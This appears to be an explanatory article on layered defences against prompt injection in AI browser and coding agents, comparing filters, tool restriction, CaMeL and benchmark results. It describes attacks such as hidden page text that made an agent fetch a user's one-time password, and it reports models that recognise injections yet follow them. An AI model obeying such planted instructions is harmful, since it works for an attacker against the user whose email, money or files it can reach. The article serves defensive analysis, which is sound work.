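A boundary filter is rarely an agent's only protection. Developers also train models to ignore instructions in web pages, and they can limit an agent's powers. A filter stops some attacks that would get past these other layers, but fewer than you would expect from multiplying error rates, because filters and models tend to fail on the same attacks.

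### The other layers and what they cost

In training, developers show the model many pages containing hidden instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This adds no delay when the agent runs. It is hard to measure how many tasks the agent fails because of this training, since developers release only the trained model. These failures are most likely in open requests, where the agent is supposed to take instructions from a page.

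The agent's software can also mark retrieved text as untrusted, for example by putting special symbols around it and telling the model not to obey anything between them. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in their original AgentDojo experiments, the attack success rate fell from about 58% to 42%, and the agent completed at least as many ordinary tasks as it did without the marking.

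Limiting the agent's tools worked much better. In the same experiments, the model chose the tools it would need after seeing only the user's request, and the software withheld the rest. Attack success fell to about 7%, again without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. An agent that has only a calendar tool cannot send money, whatever instructions a page contains. But the method fails if the attack needs the same tools as the task, as in 17% of the test cases, or if the agent cannot tell which tools it needs until it has read something.

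Other limits, such as OpenAI's check on web addresses, control where an agent can send data. They block legitimate tasks that require contacting an address the rules forbid.

An agent can also ask the user before it makes a payment, sends a message or deletes a file. This causes little delay while the user is watching, but an overnight job stops until somebody answers. People who see many of these questions may start approving them without reading.

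CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps untrusted text from determining which actions an agent takes. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file. One model receives only this request and writes a short program that reads the file, finds the amount and the account number, and sends the payment. Another model, which has no tools, reads the bill and supplies the two values. Ordinary software then runs the program. If the bill contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, the agent doesn't forward them, because the program has no step for doing so.

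An attacker could still put a different account number in the bill. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and applies rules before every tool call. For example, a rule might require the user to approve any payment to an account number that came from a file. The agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it.

CaMeL has two weaknesses for web agents. It does not protect against false statements on a page, so a summary can still repeat an attacker's claim that a fraudulent shop is the official one. It also needs the agent to write its whole program in advance, which the agent cannot do if it must look at each page before deciding where to click.

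### Models that recognise an injection and still follow it

A separate check may still be useful when a model can recognise injections, because the model can follow them anyway. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models on pages from their BrowseSafe++ benchmark. In one run, each model classified the Markdown version of a page as injected or harmless. In another, it carried out a user's task on the same page, with simulated tools for opening addresses, sending emails, submitting forms and saving notes. The models followed the injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of these (74.15%), the same model had identified the page as an attack in the classification run.

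The models had different prompts in the two runs, which probably explains much of this. The classification prompt described the signs of an attack, and the model only had to decide whether the page contained one. The task prompt instructed the model to work out every step the request needed, carry out each one and not pause for confirmation. A model following that prompt can mistake an injected instruction for one of the steps.

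The judge model counted any movement towards the injected instruction as "following" it, including a change of tone or an attempted tool call. By this standard, Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. In the separate test of whether the attacker's goal was met, the original injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 in only 2.05% of tasks.

The 74.15% figure also combines results from very different models. Llama 3.1 8B found only about 16% of the injections in Markdown, and on 18.95% of pages it missed the injection and followed it. Having the same model check those pages again would not have helped.

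For the stronger models, the result favours a separate check, since a model that only classifies the page often detects injections that it misses while working. But false alarms cancel much of the benefit. The next table shows the case where each model checks its own pages, the software blocks every page the model flags, and one page in a thousand contains an injection. The last column is calculated from the other two.

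| Model | Injected pages flagged but followed | Harmless pages wrongly flagged | Harmless pages blocked for each case prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.83% | 3.77% | 240 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.74% | 20.98% | 1,060 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.12% | 15.43% | 2,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.90% | 19.18% | 6,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.59% | 15.10% | 9,500 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.97% | 21.21% | 10,800 |

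A filter helps least with models that seldom follow an injection they can recognise, because it has few failures to prevent but still raises false alarms at the usual rate. At its stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard, a small dedicated classifier, raises about one-seventeenth as many false alarms on Markdown pages as GPT-6 Astra, but it also misses more injections.

### Why two layers do not simply multiply

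Suppose a filter misses 2% of injections and the model obeys 2% of the injections it receives. If these errors are independent, an attack gets past both layers with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Without assuming independence, the formula is

P(success) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys | filter misses)

The last term, how often the model obeys the injections that the filter misses, can be much higher than 2%. An injection written as an ordinary work request may get past both layers because it contains no suspicious command for the filter to detect and gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. If the model obeys a quarter of the injections that the filter misses, the attack success rate is 0.5%, more than 12 times the first estimate. If it obeys all of them, the rate is 2%, and the two layers together are no better than either one alone.

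The test of BrowseSafe-Guard with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite suggests that an agent could plausibly obey a quarter of the injections its filter misses. If the filter's errors and the agent's were independent, about two of the original injections would have succeeded, but 14 did. The filter missed about 56 pages, so if all 14 successes came from those pages, the agent obeyed 25% of the injections on them. The true share may be lower, because some attacks can succeed even on a blocked page.

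Repeated attempts raise the risk further. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| How often the model obeys what a 2% filter misses | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 64 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 27% | 63% |
| 100% | 2% | 18% | 73% | 98% |

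Real attempts are not independent. On some tasks, every attempt fails, which makes the formula too pessimistic. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an attacker who learns from each failure can raise p from one attempt to the next.

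### What developers run, and what they report

Anthropic publishes detailed results in its system cards, the reports developers release about tests of a new model. Its card for Claude Opus 4.8 separated injection results by type of environment, which other developers' cards did not do, according to VentureBeat.

Many of Anthropic's products use what it calls probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The model may already be reading the text during this check, so the probes may not strictly be boundary filters. A setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

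The browser and computer-use results in the table come from Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and the coding results come from its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. All the models could reason before answering. The safeguards are auto mode in the browser test and probes alone in the computer-use and coding tests. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
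|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, older attacker | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
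| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The browser result is too weak to support the headline The Decoder gave it, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode also checks outgoing actions, so the result does not show what the filter on incoming text achieved. Each scenario had only 10 attempts, and according to the September card, testers developed the browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they had not adapted their text to auto mode. Even for attacks of this kind, zero broken scenarios out of 129 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%.

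The probes did less in computer use, where the model works through a graphical interface. There they stopped just over a quarter of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with about 80% against Opus 5 in the coding test with the stronger attacker. Gray Swan, a security company, made that coding test deliberately hard by training an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test and giving it 200 attempts at each. Even with the probes, the attacker succeeded at least once in every scenario against Opus 5.

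The results for Sonnet 5 are the clearest sign that models and filters share blind spots. Gray Swan trains its attacker on earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newer ones. With Opus 5, the probes let through about a fifth of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. If they had done the same with Sonnet 5, the attack success rate would have fallen from 19.47% to about 4%, but it fell only to 15.76%. The probes added least to the most resistant model, apparently because they missed the same attacks it did.

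Safeguards can also interfere with each other. A different classifier, meant to prevent help with cyberattacks, sends suspicious requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, this happened to 95% of the requests that received a valid response. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier had sent the injections to a model that was easier to fool, and the probes then had to compensate. In the same test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests and none of Sonnet 5's, so differences between the models in the table partly reflect how often Opus 4.8 answered for them.

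How much a filter helps depends on its quality. In an earlier browser test with an adaptive attacker, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards included a filter but lowered the rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5.

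Choosing a resistant model can matter more than adding a filter. On a collection of 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 without injection probes in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most others. In BrowseSafe++, adaptive attacks with goals that required an action succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 with no filter, compared with 66.67% against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with BrowseSafe-Guard.

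Other developers also combine several layers:

- **Perplexity**, where Chen and colleagues work, screens the pages its browser agent reads with a classifier and a set of text patterns.
- **Google** described its plans for the Chrome browser in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025). A classifier looks for injections while the agent's model works, and a separate model that never sees the page's text compares each proposed action with the user's request.
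- **Microsoft** uses carefully worded system prompts, markers around untrusted text (a method it calls spotlighting) and its Prompt Shields filter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. It has also developed FIDES, which, like CaMeL, tracks where data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it.
- **OpenAI**, which uses the address check mentioned above, has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder reports.

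### The dispute over filters that sometimes fail

Vardanyan (2025), who founded a company that makes a browser agent, argues in *Building Browser Agents* against relying on filters to protect an agent with wide powers. Vardanyan considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable when the agent can use someone's email, bank account and company systems. Detection makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not rule out any type of attack. Vardanyan therefore wants specialised agents whose limits are written in ordinary code, so that safety does not depend on a model's judgement. Willison similarly argues that a filter that catches 95% of attacks would count as a failure in web security.

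In one of Vardanyan's examples, the browser company Brave demonstrated an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but hidden text on the page made the agent fetch a one-time password from the user's email. An agent that could not open the mailbox while summarising a web page would have been safe from this attack, whether or not a filter recognised the text.

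Anthropic defends using imperfect layers by arguing that its probes and its check on outgoing actions fail independently, so an attacker has to defeat both. It also points out that real attackers usually do not know how their target is set up, and that every extra attempt increases the chance of detection. Chen and colleagues' results partly support this view. Their filter raised the average number of attempts an attacker needed from about 10 to 17, and they conclude that it slows attackers but does not stop them.

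The browser test does not provide enough evidence that checks on incoming text and outgoing actions fail independently. The two checks look at different things, so they probably miss fewer of the same attacks than a filter and a model that both read the same page. But Anthropic reports only their combined result, so outsiders cannot calculate how often both fail together.

The number of targets also weakens the argument about cost. Anthropic itself notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. If a million agents read the email, a success rate of 0.5% would give the attacker 5,000 victims, and a rate of 0.04% would still give 400. An attack may still be profitable after a filter has made each attempt much less likely to work, so Vardanyan has the better case wherever a single success can empty an account or expose a company's files.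 In those cases, the developer needs a limit on the agent's powers that holds even when the filter and the model both fail.

Limiting an agent's powers does little to stop attacks on its answer. An agent that can only read pages and write summaries cannot send money, but it can still recommend a fraudulent shop. Only the model's own resistance and the filter can prevent that. When attackers had 64 attempts to change the answer, the BrowseSafe-Guard filter lowered their success rate only from 98.00% to 91.29%.
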